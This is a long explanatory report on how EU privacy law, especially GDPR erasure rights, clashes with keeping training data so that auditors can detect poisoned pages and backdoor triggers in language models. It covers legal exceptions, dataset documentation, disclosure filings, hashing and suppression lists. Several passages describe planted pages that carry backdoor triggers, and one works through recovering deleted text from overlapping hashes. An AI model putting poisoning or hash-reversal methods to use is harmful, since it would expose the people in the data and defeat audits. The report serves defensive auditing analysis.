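| Article 53(1)(a) | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Keep technical documentation up to date |
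| Article 91 | General-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Supply information on request |
| Article 92 | General-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Give access to the model |
| Article 75a(6)(b) | Systems built on the company's own model, and those of very large platforms | 2 August 2026 | Retain whatever data the AI Office orders |

Most developers therefore usually can't rely on a legal obligation to justify keeping training data, because the law generally requires them to keep documentation, not the data itself. If legislators passed a proportionate law requiring developers to store training data for auditors, Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR would cover that storage. The exception for public interest tasks also depends on legislation. A private company can't simply give itself such a task, but a law could give one to a public audit body.

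### Bias correction: delete the data, keep the reasons

A developer may need to know who has an illness to check whether a model treats those people unfairly. The GDPR normally prohibits using such data, but Article 4a of the AI Act allows it for this kind of safety check under strict conditions. Before 27 July 2026, the rule was in Article 10(5).

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, developers may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must restrict and document access to the data, and may not pass it to anyone else. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. But they must also record why they needed the data and why other data wouldn't work.

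The statute thus requires the developer to delete the data but keep the record. An auditor who arrives years later can read the developer's reasons but can't rerun the test on the same people's data. Because the statute bans sharing, the developer also can't avoid deletion by depositing the data with an outside auditor. Article 59, which covers testing under a regulator's supervision, similarly requires the developer to delete the personal data when the testing ends and keep a detailed description of the process along with the results.

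The old rule covered only developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use high-risk systems built by someone else. The EU's data protection bodies worried about this extension. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 they recommended keeping the requirement of strict necessity. The final text keeps that requirement.

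Article 4a doesn't settle what should happen to ordinary training data. The GDPR already limits how long organisations may keep personal data, so legislators had no need to repeat that for every dataset. Ordering deletion in Article 4a need not mean they expected organisations to keep other data. The article does show that EU legislators considered a safety check that needs sensitive data, and were content for auditors to have only the paperwork afterwards.

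### Legal claims and legal holds

A developer may keep personal data that it needs to bring or defend against a legal claim. If a user sues over damage caused by the backdoor, or the developer wants to sue the attacker, the developer can keep R as evidence. But the claim has to be reasonably specific. Otherwise, developers could avoid erasing almost any document by saying it might matter in some future lawsuit.

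Courts can also require organisations to preserve data. A legal hold is a duty to keep material that may be evidence in a case, even if the organisation would normally delete it. The best-known recent example in AI is the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI. The preservation dispute in that case concerned output logs of ChatGPT's conversations with users, not training data.

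The publishers wanted OpenAI to stop deleting these logs because they might contain copies of news articles. At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of them. She asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to preserving everything, citing its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations" around the world.

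On 13 May 2025 the judge changed course. Wang (2025) explains in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve and separate those chats without a court order, and that the publishers had suggested the number of deleted conversations was significant. She ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. Within days she refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

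The order put OpenAI in a difficult position with its European users. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or national law, so an American court order doesn't qualify. OpenAI would have had to rely on the exception for legal claims, and it is doubtful that that exception covers every deleted conversation of people who had nothing to do with the case.

The two sides negotiated an end to the order. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains that the publishers had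 identified, wherever the users were.

In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million of the logs, all from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, as Bloomberg Law reports in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

A court could order a training set preserved in the same way if a lawsuit concerned its contents. That might happen to preserve R, but it would be a poor substitute for a retention policy. A legal hold covers only what is relevant to the lawsuit, which in a copyright case would mainly be the plaintiffs' works. The court or the parties can end the hold, and safety auditors have no automatic right to see the material.

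The judge's questions in January are still a useful model for auditing. She first looked for a way to set aside the disputed data and protect the people in it. A developer that can isolate a small, relevant part of its training set is in a better position than one that can only keep everything or delete everything.

### Research

The research exception applies only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. That is hard to show for one page in a billion. Deleting P would have almost no effect on a study of leaked test questions. It would do more harm to a study that repeats training step by step, like the demonstration by Donaghy and colleagues, because a single missing document invalidates the check of the training step that used it.

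Whether the research exception applies also depends on the purpose of the work. A university group that studies poisoning and publishes its methods is doing scientific research in the ordinary sense. A company that uses the same techniques to check its own product for defects would have more trouble claiming the exception, especially if it keeps the results secret.

An article of the GDPR lets organisations store personal data for longer if they use it solely for scientific research and take measures to protect people's rights. TechGDPR quotes this article but describes keeping personal data for academic purposes after training as "legally indefensible", which seems too strict.

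The AI Act doesn't apply to models built and put into service solely for scientific research. The developer of such a model can't cite the Act as a legal obligation to keep R, but it has the best case under the research exception. A commercial developer can argue that the Act obliges it to keep R but has a weaker case under the research exception, and neither argument is strong.

### Restricting data instead of erasing it

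Restricting processing under Article 18 of the GDPR seems like an ideal compromise for R. The developer would store the page but not otherwise use it, so the page would stay out of future training sets and remain available if somebody discovered the backdoor.

But restriction is a right of the person named in the data, and the developer can't choose it as a permanent alternative to erasure. A person can demand it in four situations:

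1. They dispute the data's accuracy, and the organisation needs time to check.
2. The use of the data is unlawful, but they prefer restriction to erasure.
3. The organisation no longer needs the data, but they need it for a legal claim.
4. They have objected to the use of the data, and the organisation is still considering whether its own reasons are more important.

The developer can also restrict R while it decides on an erasure request, but it must decide within three months. If nobody suspects R for a year, the developer will have deleted it about nine months too early.

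During those months, Article 18 lets the developer store the page but otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for important reasons of public interest. Scanning the page for signs of poisoning might count as protecting the model's users, but that argument would be weak if the developer had no specific reason to suspect the page. Asking for consent would be safer, and some people might well agree to a security check before deletion.

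If the attacker invented the page, the person named in R knows that it is false, even if the developer doesn't. They might want the developer to preserve it as evidence against whoever wrote it, and Article 18 lets them ask for that. A request form that offered this option and asked whether the page was genuine could preserve some planted pages with almost no extra work. The form wouldn't help if the attacker had used their own name, or had copied a real page and added a trigger.

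### Voluntary audits and the right to object

Most safety audits are voluntary, so a developer who keeps personal data for them would have to rely on legitimate interest, the usual legal basis for scraped data. Finding backdoors is clearly a legitimate aim, but the balancing test is harder to pass.

A developer can invoke legitimate interest when a person objects to the use of their data, but it isn't one of the exceptions to erasure in Article 17(3). If the developer can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests, the objection fails, and so does any erasure request based on it. The EDPB found that some organisations refused requests on the basis of legitimate interest without properly weighing it against the person's interests.

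The possibility that auditors might need a page one day is a weak reason to refuse an objection, because it applies equally to every page in the training set. If it were enough, the developer could refuse every objection, and the right to object would have no effect. A reason specific to the page is much stronger. For example, if the disputed page contains a strange phrase that also appears on 200 unrelated sites, the developer can explain why it needs that page and what harm might follow from losing it.

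Even a specific reason may not be enough for P, because legitimate interest isn't an exception to the GDPR's ban on using health data.

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025, as part of a larger package. One proposal would have confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI, but it would also have given people an unconditional right to object. That would have been bad for auditors, because even a developer with excellent reasons to keep R could no longer have refused an objection. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), from ztfr.eu, reports that the proposal was rejected in the Council, which represents the member states.

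Another proposal would require developers to erase sensitive data that ends up in a training set by accident. If erasing it took disproportionate effort, they could keep it under protection. The Council wanted to let them keep it only if erasure was impossible or "manifestly disproportionate". Deleting a single post from a stored dataset is neither, so they would still have to delete P. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the GDPR changes were still under negotiation.

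### May the developer keep R?

If the person named in R has a valid ground for erasure and nobody suspects the page, the developer has to delete it. No law requires the developer to keep R's text, no legal claim involves it, and a general wish to help future auditors isn't a compelling reason.

If the developer finds evidence of poisoning before it deletes the page, it could keep R to prepare a claim against the attacker, or argue that protecting its users is a compelling reason to refuse the objection. It would have to keep R if the AI Office ordered it to preserve the evidence. In each case the developer should move R out of the main dataset, limit who can read it, write down why it refused the request, and delete the page when the investigation and any legal proceedings are over.

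This makes early detection much more valuable. By scanning for unusual repeated phrases before each batch of deletions, the developer could find planted pages while it may still lawfully keep them. The scan would have to cover the whole dataset as a routine security check, because the developer mostly may not use restricted pages. It would miss some planted pages, and for those the developer would have only the records it may lawfully keep without the text.

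## Dataset documentation that survives deletion

A description of a dataset usually names nobody, so a developer can keep it after erasing the text. For example, a record that the imaginary developer collected 40,000 pages from a gardening forum during 2024 reveals nothing about any particular person who posted there. These descriptions make up levels 1 and 2. On their own, they can answer only two of the nine audit questions listed earlier: whether the developer filtered for a certain test, and whether the training data is older than the test. They can still narrow other searches if they are detailed and correct.

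### What the main proposals record

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposes that every dataset come with written answers to a standard set of questions, as electronic components come with specification sheets. The questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. One is whether the dataset depends on outside resources, such as websites, and whether anyone guarantees that these will stay the same. Attackers exploit the lack of such a guarantee when they buy expired domains. Other questions cover whether the creators will delete entries later, how they will tell users, and whether they will keep older versions available.

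Researchers at Google proposed Data Cards in 2022 as structured summaries for readers with different levels of technical knowledge. They focus more on the reasons for decisions, such as why a dataset's creators chose a source.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published provenance standards for data that businesses exchange. The fields include the dataset's issuer, when and how the data originated, its licence and the release date of the previous version. The standards would suit a developer who buys fine-tuning data from contractors, because each delivery would come with its own record.

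Croissant, a machine-readable format from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists the files that make up a dataset, with a hash for each, and describes their structure. Its recommended version numbering treats the removal of existing data as a major change, so a developer who erased P from version 1.0 would call the result version 2.0.

None of the four requires an entry for each document, so a developer could complete all of them for its billion documents without mentioning P, Q or R.

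### Missing and incorrect documentation

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited the licences and sources of more than 1,800 text datasets, most of them for fine-tuning. It found that popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. Dates and sources may be more reliable than licences, but a developer that copies a hosting site's description into its records will copy the errors too.

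Such errors are much harder to find after deletion. The researchers could trace a dataset back to its origin and compare the two, but if the developer has erased a collection, an auditor who doubts its description has nothing to compare it with.

Companies also publish less documentation than they could. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. Twenty of the indicators concern training data, one of the topics companies disclosed least about. Across all topics, scores averaged about 41 and ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The average was 58 the year before, but the indicators and the companies changed, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

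The scores measure what companies publish, so a company with a low score might still have excellent private records. A high score wouldn't help much in finding R. The indicator for web crawling covers the crawler's name and how sites can opt out, and several other indicators cover only the five largest sources of each type. The index also includes an indicator for a public change log for the model, but not one for the dataset.

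Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on. Privacy law doesn't explain this, because a count of leaked questions for each test is a level 1 record that contains no personal data. The developer can calculate it before deleting anything and keep it indefinitely.

### What developers have to publish

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets and the crawlers they used, and state when the crawlers collected data. If they used another company's model to write training data, they must name that model, which would help an auditor investigating subliminal learning. For scraped pages, they must list the top 10% of domains by content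 collected, though smaller companies can list fewer.

The 10% rule is useful to publishers who want to know whether a developer used their articles. It is much less useful for finding poisoned data, because an attacker who buys expired domains will mostly get small sites that developers don't have to list.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022 (Goodwin, *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). The summary's twelve categories include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the data contains personal information, how the developer cleaned it, when it was collected and when the developer first used it.

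Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, a developer who can't notify everyone individually has to publicly and precisely indicate its sources. If it can't reasonably list them all, it should list as many as possible, describe the types it left out and explain why. The board recommends recording when the developer scraped the data to show how current it is, which would also help an auditor check for expired domains. A developer who uses somebody else's scraped dataset should tell people how to contact whoever collected it. The consultation on these draft recommendations ran until 30 October 2026, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean*.

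| Rule | Sources to publish | Dates to publish | Would R's site appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission template | Large public datasets and the top 10% of scraped domains | Period of collection | Only if it is one of the larger sites |
| AB 2013 | A summary of sources or owners | Period of collection and first use | Probably not |
| Draft EDPB guidelines | As many sources as possible, ideally with page addresses | Ideally the date or period of collection | Probably, if the developer follows the advice |

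### How detailed the filings have been

The first California filings were vague. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labelers, most of which an auditor could have guessed. The news site PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's early filing was similarly general. Model Republic's commentary *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* concludes that Anthropic's filing doesn't meet the spirit of the law, but also treats some required details, such as certain dates, as unimportant. For auditors, however, dates are among the most useful parts of the summary.

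Even these summaries face a legal challenge. xAI sued California, arguing that AB 2013 forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI appealed. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warn that a free speech victory for xAI would open every other state law on AI transparency to challenge. They filed a brief supporting California, so they aren't neutral, but the concern seems reasonable.

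Europe at first had better summaries, but from fewer developers. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed the five summaries they could find in March 2026. Four passed, with Apertus getting top marks, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none that followed the template. The Commission couldn't enforce the rule until August.

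Releasing a model openly doesn't guarantee good data documentation either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The publicly funded team behind Apertus managed this work, so cost is a poor excuse for a large company. Fear of copyright lawsuits is a more likely explanation. Orr notes that such lawsuits have given developers a reason to stay vague.

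More detail might not be enough. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that disclosure rules like these fall short of their own goals. Orr objects that documentation tends to tidy up a messy process afterwards and leave out why the developer made each choice. For example, outsiders don't know how the large developers' crawlers discover new pages or decide which to collect first.

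An auditor looking for R doesn't need most of the reasons, but would want to know how the crawler found the page. If the crawler followed a link from another site, that site might lead to more of the attacker's pages.

### When a web address identifies someone

The draft guidelines encourage developers to publish page addresses, but an address can itself be personal data. Suppose P's address contains the forum's name, the username "jane-roe" and the words "my-diabetes-diagnosis". Anyone who reads it learns who wrote the post and what illness she has, even after the post is deleted.

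When the developer erases P, it can shorten the address to the domain name, so that the source list shows only how many pages came from the forum each month. This works well for a forum with thousands of members, but not for a personal website whose domain is the owner's name. The developer would have to move that site into a group such as "personal sites, 2024". An attacker could buy this kind of small site, and the auditor would then no longer have the domain name as a clue.

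Updating a public list can also reveal which pages were removed from the dataset. If the developer publishes every page address in one version and omits the removed pages from the next, anyone who saved the old list can compare the two and find the pages that people wanted erased, many of which may still be online. A public list of domains is much safer, because removing one page from a large forum doesn't change the list. The developer can keep in a private record the page addresses it may lawfully retain.

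### Keeping a datasheet true

Once a developer deletes training data, a single datasheet cannot match both the data still stored and the data the model trained on. The developer can solve this by leaving each version's description unchanged and logging the changes between versions.

The public disclosure rules don't ensure this. Under AB 2013, developers must update their disclosure when they substantially modify the AI system, according to Mondaq's *AI Legal Updates*. Erasing P from a stored dataset doesn't modify the system. The Commission's template similarly requires developers to update their summaries after further training.

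A minimal log for the imaginary developer might look like this:

| Version | Date | Documents removed | Documents left | Reason | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 March 2025 | None | 1,000,000,000 | First complete version | Model A |
| 2.0 | 30 June 2025 | 1,840 | 999,998,160 | Erasure requests | None |
| 3.0 | 30 September 2025 | 2,115 | 999,996,045 | Erasure requests | None |
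| 4.0 | 15 January 2026 | 3,400,000 | 996,596,045 | Settlement over one collection | Model B |

P and R are among the 1,840 documents removed before version 2.0, but the log doesn't identify them. The developer still has to erase each page on time, but it logs the deletions in quarterly groups, with an extra entry if it starts training a model between quarterly entries. A separate entry for every deletion would be riskier, since someone who knows when Jane Roe complained could work out which entry was hers.

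Counts for each source and month would make the log more useful, but small counts can identify people. An entry such as "One page removed from a diabetes forum" nearly identifies P. Statistical offices often hide counts below a certain size for this reason, and the developer could avoid small counts by combining small sources.

An auditor who searches version 4.0 for problems in Model A can see from the log that 3,403,955 of the original documents, or about 0.34%, are missing. Most came from one collection, so the auditor can look for another copy of that collection. The 3,955 pages erased on request matter little in a search for leaked test questions, but they could include every page an attacker planted, so finding no trace of the attacker's trigger in version 4.0 doesn't show that version 1.0 was free of it.

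The developer should log each change as it makes it, because the log may be impossible to reconstruct later. Documents are also central to how Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises AI. Its September report on that supervision, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls. Between 2021 and 2025, the regulator dealt with about 180 AI products and services and assessed thousands of pages of risk assessments and other compliance documents, it said when it released the report (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these cases ended in recommendations.

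Transparency issues came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). The regulator holds that telling people afterwards about the use of their data doesn't make up for failing to tell them beforehand. This rule protects the people in the data and doesn't require a version log for auditors, but a developer who has to describe its sources before training could save that description as the version 1.0 entry with little extra work.

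### Looking for R with documentation alone

Suppose R was a post on the gardening forum. The developer has erased its text, its address and its level 3 entry, and kept only the version log and a table of sources and months. A user then reports that a two-word phrase makes Model A write gibberish.

The auditor can't identify the gardening forum from the table alone and needs a lead from somewhere else. Perhaps another company finds planted pages in its own data and publishes the names of 30 sites that hosted them. The table shows that the developer collected pages from 22 of these sites, mostly in November 2024. The gardening forum is one of the 22 and contributed about 3,300 pages that month.

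The auditor can now focus on one forum and one month, which narrows the search from a billion documents to a few thousand. The log shows that Model A trained on the dataset version that included them. But the auditor can't tell which page was R, what it said or whether it contained the trigger. The attacker might have added the phrase after the developer's crawler visited.

The investigation can continue only if someone else kept a copy. If the developer took its pages from Common Crawl, the snapshot's name is a level 2 record that contains no personal data. The auditor can use it to fetch the forum's pages and search them for the phrase, unless someone has removed R from the archive too. The auditor would then hold personal data about the person named in R and would need their own legal basis for holding it. Access to the content also makes a large difference in other safety work. Whitmer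 and Rashkovich point out that the public learned about child sexual abuse material in a popular image dataset only because outside researchers could inspect it.

If the developer used its own crawler and no archive has the page, the auditor has only a month and the name of a forum.

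## Keeping hashes of deleted data

A hash of R would greatly help an auditor who otherwise knows only that R came from a gardening forum in November 2024. If a possible copy of the page turned up in another company's data, the auditor could hash it and check whether the two values matched. A hash made with SHA-256, a common standard, takes up 32 bytes however long the document is, so hashes of the imaginary developer's billion documents would fit in 32 gigabytes.

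Keeping hashes of deleted pages about people is usually not harmless. Although nobody can read a hash or run SHA-256 backwards, anyone who obtains the list can run the same test as an auditor, by hashing a copy of a page and checking whether the result is on the list.

### Four kinds of hash

A plain hash depends only on the text and a published formula, so anyone with a copy of a document can compute its hash and look for it in the list. Two organisations can also compare their lists without showing each other any documents.

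To make a salted hash, the developer adds a random value, the salt, to the text before hashing it. If each document has its own salt, an auditor has to hash the suspicious page once for every entry in the list. For a 4-kilobyte page and a billion salts, that means hashing 4 trillion bytes. One processor core can realistically hash a billion bytes a second, so this would take it a little over an hour. Salts prevent companies from comparing lists, since the same page gets a different hash each time. They also let the developer disable a single entry, because once it deletes P's salt, nobody can match P's hash to anything.

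A keyed hash depends on a secret key, usually the same one for every document. Auditors without the key can't check a page against the list of hashes themselves, but they can send the page to whoever has the key. Deleting the key makes the whole list unusable.

Similarity-preserving hashes give similar items similar values. MinHash does this for text. For images, the best-known example is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which finds pictures similar to an existing one (Fortune, 2023). With this kind of hash, an auditor can still recognize a page after someone corrects a typo or adds a comment.

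| Kind of hash | What the tester needs | Finds edited copies? | How the developer can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A copy of the text | No | Delete the hash |
| Salted | A copy of the text and the salts | No | Delete the hash or its salt |
| Keyed | A copy of the text, and the key or the key holder's help | No | Delete the hash, or delete the key to disable all entries |
| Similarity-preserving | A copy of the text or something close to it | Yes, if the changes are small | Delete the hash |

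Whichever kind the developer keeps, the auditor has to supply something to compare it with.

### A test for auditors is a test for everyone

The main problem with keeping hashes of erased pages doesn't depend on the type of hash:

1. An auditor wants to confirm that a particular document was in the training set.
2. To do so, the auditor needs access to the record and a copy of the document.
3. The test gives the same answer whoever runs it.
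4. Anyone else with the same access and a copy can therefore confirm it too.

Better cryptography can't get around this. The developer can only limit who may query the hashes, for how long, and how often. A secret key limits who, deleting the key on a fixed date limits how long, and a service that runs the queries can limit how often. For example, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) used a matching service to look for known child abuse images in a public dataset. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the service accepted about five queries a second by default.

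The best argument for letting developers keep hashes is probably that a confirmation seems to do little harm if P is still on the forum. Anyone with a copy already knows what Jane Roe wrote about her diabetes, and they learn only that a developer once trained a model on it.

It is less convincing if Jane Roe has since deleted the post from the forum. Someone who saved the text could then use the developer's record to prove that the post was genuine. Inclusion in some lists also reveals information. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB gives the example of a dataset about members of a rowing club. Anyone who can work out that Alex's data was in it learns that Alex is a member. Lists of pages that a classifier labeled as health-related, or that people asked the developer to erase, have the same problem.

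The argument has one exception, because auditors don't always need to know about a particular document. To find out whether a test leaked, it may be enough to know that roughly 180 of its 500 questions appear in the training set, so a service could return only rounded counts. Somebody could still submit the same batch with and without P and compare the results, so the service would also have to add small random errors or refuse overlapping batches. This could work well for leaked tests, but not for R, where the auditor needs an answer about one page.

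### Guessing what a hash stands for

An attacker can recover a short item from its hash without having a copy of the item, by trying every possible value. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a good graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second, so an attacker could try them all in under ten seconds. A plain hash of a phone number is therefore hardly more private than the number itself.

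If every number has its own salt and the attacker also has the salts, the attacker needs another ten seconds for each entry, which is still very little time. A secret key of 128 random bits stops the attack because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, too many to try.

Usernames, email addresses and many page addresses are almost as easy to guess as phone numbers, and so are short sentences with a predictable form. A million names combined with a thousand illnesses give a billion versions of "Jane Roe has diabetes", which a computer can hash in one second.

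An attacker can't guess a long forum post this way, because even 20 words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. But P came from the public web, so the attacker can look for a copy instead. Someone who stole a list of plain hashes could hash all 36.5 trillion bytes of the Olmo web pool in about ten hours on one processor core and identify every entry with an exact copy in the pool. Both an attacker and an auditor would have to extract the text from each page exactly as the developer had done.

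Hashes of short passages carry a further risk. The section on leaked test questions described hashing every run of 13 words, so that auditors can find a question in the middle of a page. If the runs overlap, an attacker can use their hashes to recover the entire text. Suppose the developer hashes runs of 13 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the attacker knows the first 12 tokens of a 1,000-token post, perhaps because every post on the forum starts with the same line.

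1. The attacker tries all 100,000 tokens in 13th place, hashes each resulting run and looks for it in the list.
2. One of them matches, which reveals the 13th token.
3. The attacker drops the first token, keeps the latest 12 and finds the 14th in the same way.
4. The attacker repeats this until the end of the post.

Because the hashes overlap, an attacker can confirm each missing token separately. Recovering all 988 this way takes at most 988 × 100,000 trials, or about 100 million, which a graphics card could finish in a tenth of a second. Guessing them all at once would take up to 100,000⁹⁸⁸ trials. If several documents share a passage, the attacker may have to follow more than one continuation, but checking each one takes little compute.

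Storing only every tenth run, as suggested earlier to save space, makes the attack much harder because the attacker has to guess ten new tokens correctly before seeing a match. Random guessing could take 10⁵⁰ trials, but real sentences aren't random, so an attacker can use a language model to guess better. If the model gives each correct next token a probability of about one in ten, it gives the correct ten tokens a probability of about one in ten billion. A determined attacker might be able to make that many guesses for predictable passages.

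With keyed hashes, the attacker has to send every guess to whoever holds the key. At five queries a second, guessing the 1,000-token post would take up to 230 days and guessing the phone numbers up to 63 years, which would give the operator plenty of time to notice. Rate limits therefore prevent guessing, but they do almost nothing to stop an attacker from confirming a post they already have, since that takes a single query.

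### When a hash is personal data

The EDPB deals with hashing most directly in its final *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). A blockchain is a shared record that is very hard to edit, so the board looked for ways to avoid putting readable personal data on it. One way is to store a salted or keyed hash on the blockchain and keep the original data and the salt or key confidential elsewhere.

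The board still considers a keyed or salted hash personal data. Once the organisation deletes the key or salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided the algorithm remains secure and the key or salt has not leaked. Plain hashes generally don't protect confidentiality well enough for use on a public blockchain.

A developer's private list of hashes is safer than a public blockchain because it is less exposed and the developer can delete entries from it. But a person with access can do the same things with a hash in either place, so the developer still has to apply the general test to decide whether the hash is personal data.

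The draft anonymisation guidelines, open for consultation until 30 October 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), explain this test. Information is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if the person it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable. The chance of identification must be insignificant, but it needn't be zero. An organisation can disregard a method of identification if it is impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is prohibited by a law that people can be expected to obey.

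The hash of P is unlikely to pass this test while P is online. Someone can find the page with a web search and hash it in a fraction of a second, and the page names the person. The developer can't solve this by making auditors promise not to test P, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition. The board also warns against relying on people's lack of motivation. The developer may have to consider rogue employees and hackers as well as honest staff.

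The draft also offers three technical criteria. A dataset should contain no unique records, nobody should be able to link its records to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to draw specific and meaningful conclusions about a person from it. Document hashes are unique by design and exist so that people can link them to documents. Failing a criterion doesn't automatically make data personal, but the board considers data personal if linking it leads directly to someone's identity, as matching P's hash to P would.

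It is difficult to argue that a list of hashes is anonymous, because the list lets people check whether particular data is included. In one of the board's examples, a research institute keeps a table of medical data with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. People who know these details about a patient, and know that the patient is in the table, could link the entry to that person. The institute can argue that the table is anonymous partly because nobody likely to see it knows which patients are included.

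A developer has a better argument for keeping the hash of a page that has disappeared. If R is no longer online and no archive has a copy, nobody can match its hash to anything, so the hash may be anonymous for now. If a copy turns up later, the hash becomes personal data again, since the board expects organisations to reconsider whether data is anonymous when identification gets easier. But by then the developer may have evidence of an attack, which would be a specific reason to keep the hash.

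This might be the best legal route to keeping a useful trace of R, but the developer would have to show, page by page, that no copy is reasonably likely to surface. That is hard for anything from the public web, because other companies crawl the same sites. The draft also expressly gives no guidance on laws that require organisations to erase the original data, so it doesn't settle whether a developer that keeps the hash would satisfy an erasure request.

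Q is much simpler, because its page names nobody and its hash isn't personal data. The developer should still store Q's hash separately from P's, because the board treats a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal records as containing personal data throughout unless the organisation handles the parts separately. The developer would first have to sort its pages by whether they mention people, and automatic name detection makes mistakes.

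A hash of a page about a person usually remains personal data as long as it can be used to test whether a given page matches it. If the developer deletes P's salt, neither an outsider nor an auditor can learn anything from the remaining 32 bytes. The same is true of hiding commitments, which the next section covers.

### A narrower definition that the Council dropped

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, in the same package as its proposals on legitimate interest. Information would not have counted as personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

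IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a leaked Council draft dated 20 February 2026 removed this change. A few weeks earlier, the EDPB and the privacy supervisor for the EU's own institutions had recommended that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

The Council of the EU announced its final negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the position keeps the current definition but adds wording on pseudonymisation (making data harder to link to a person) and on when someone is identifiable.

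Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. That may take some time. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* (2026). The narrower definition could return in some form, but for now developers have to work with the existing one.

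The proposal would probably not have helped the imaginary developer much, since the developer can search the web for P as easily as anyone else. It might have helped an outside body that held only keyed hashes, without access to the key. The section on escrow and custody discusses whose ability to identify people counts.

### Suppression lists

Erasing P from the dataset doesn't remove it from the forum, so the next crawl will probably collect it again. To prevent this, the developer has to keep a record that lets it recognize P. A collection of such records is called a suppression list. Mailing companies use these lists to avoid writing to people who have asked them to stop.

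An AI developer can use a suppression list to filter new crawls, honor opt-outs and repeat earlier deletions after restoring a backup. Some laws effectively require one. California's Delete Act, for instance, requires data brokers to keep deleting newly acquired data about a person who has requested deletion, which they can't do without keeping some record of that person.

How well the list works depends on what the developer stores for each entry. P's address blocks one page but not a copy on another site, and it may contain Jane Roe's username. A hash of the page blocks exact copies anywhere, but it fails once somebody adds a reply under the post. Jane Roe's name would block every version of P, but also pages about anyone else with that name. Keyed MinHash values for each passage are probably the best compromise, since they still match after small changes and don't contain her name.

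A suppression list can be more sensitive than a list of the training data, because every entry records a deletion request. Anyone who can check a piece of data against the list can learn whether somebody wanted it erased. The developer also can't make the list anonymous by deleting the key used to hash the entries, because it could then no longer recognize the deleted data and would start collecting it again. It therefore has to keep some personal data about the people who made the requests for as long as it crawls the web.

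This is fairly easy to defend, though it sounds like a contradiction. The entry carries out her own request, whereas a hash kept for future audits mostly benefits other people. The developer should store only what it needs to recognize the page, not extras such as the health label.

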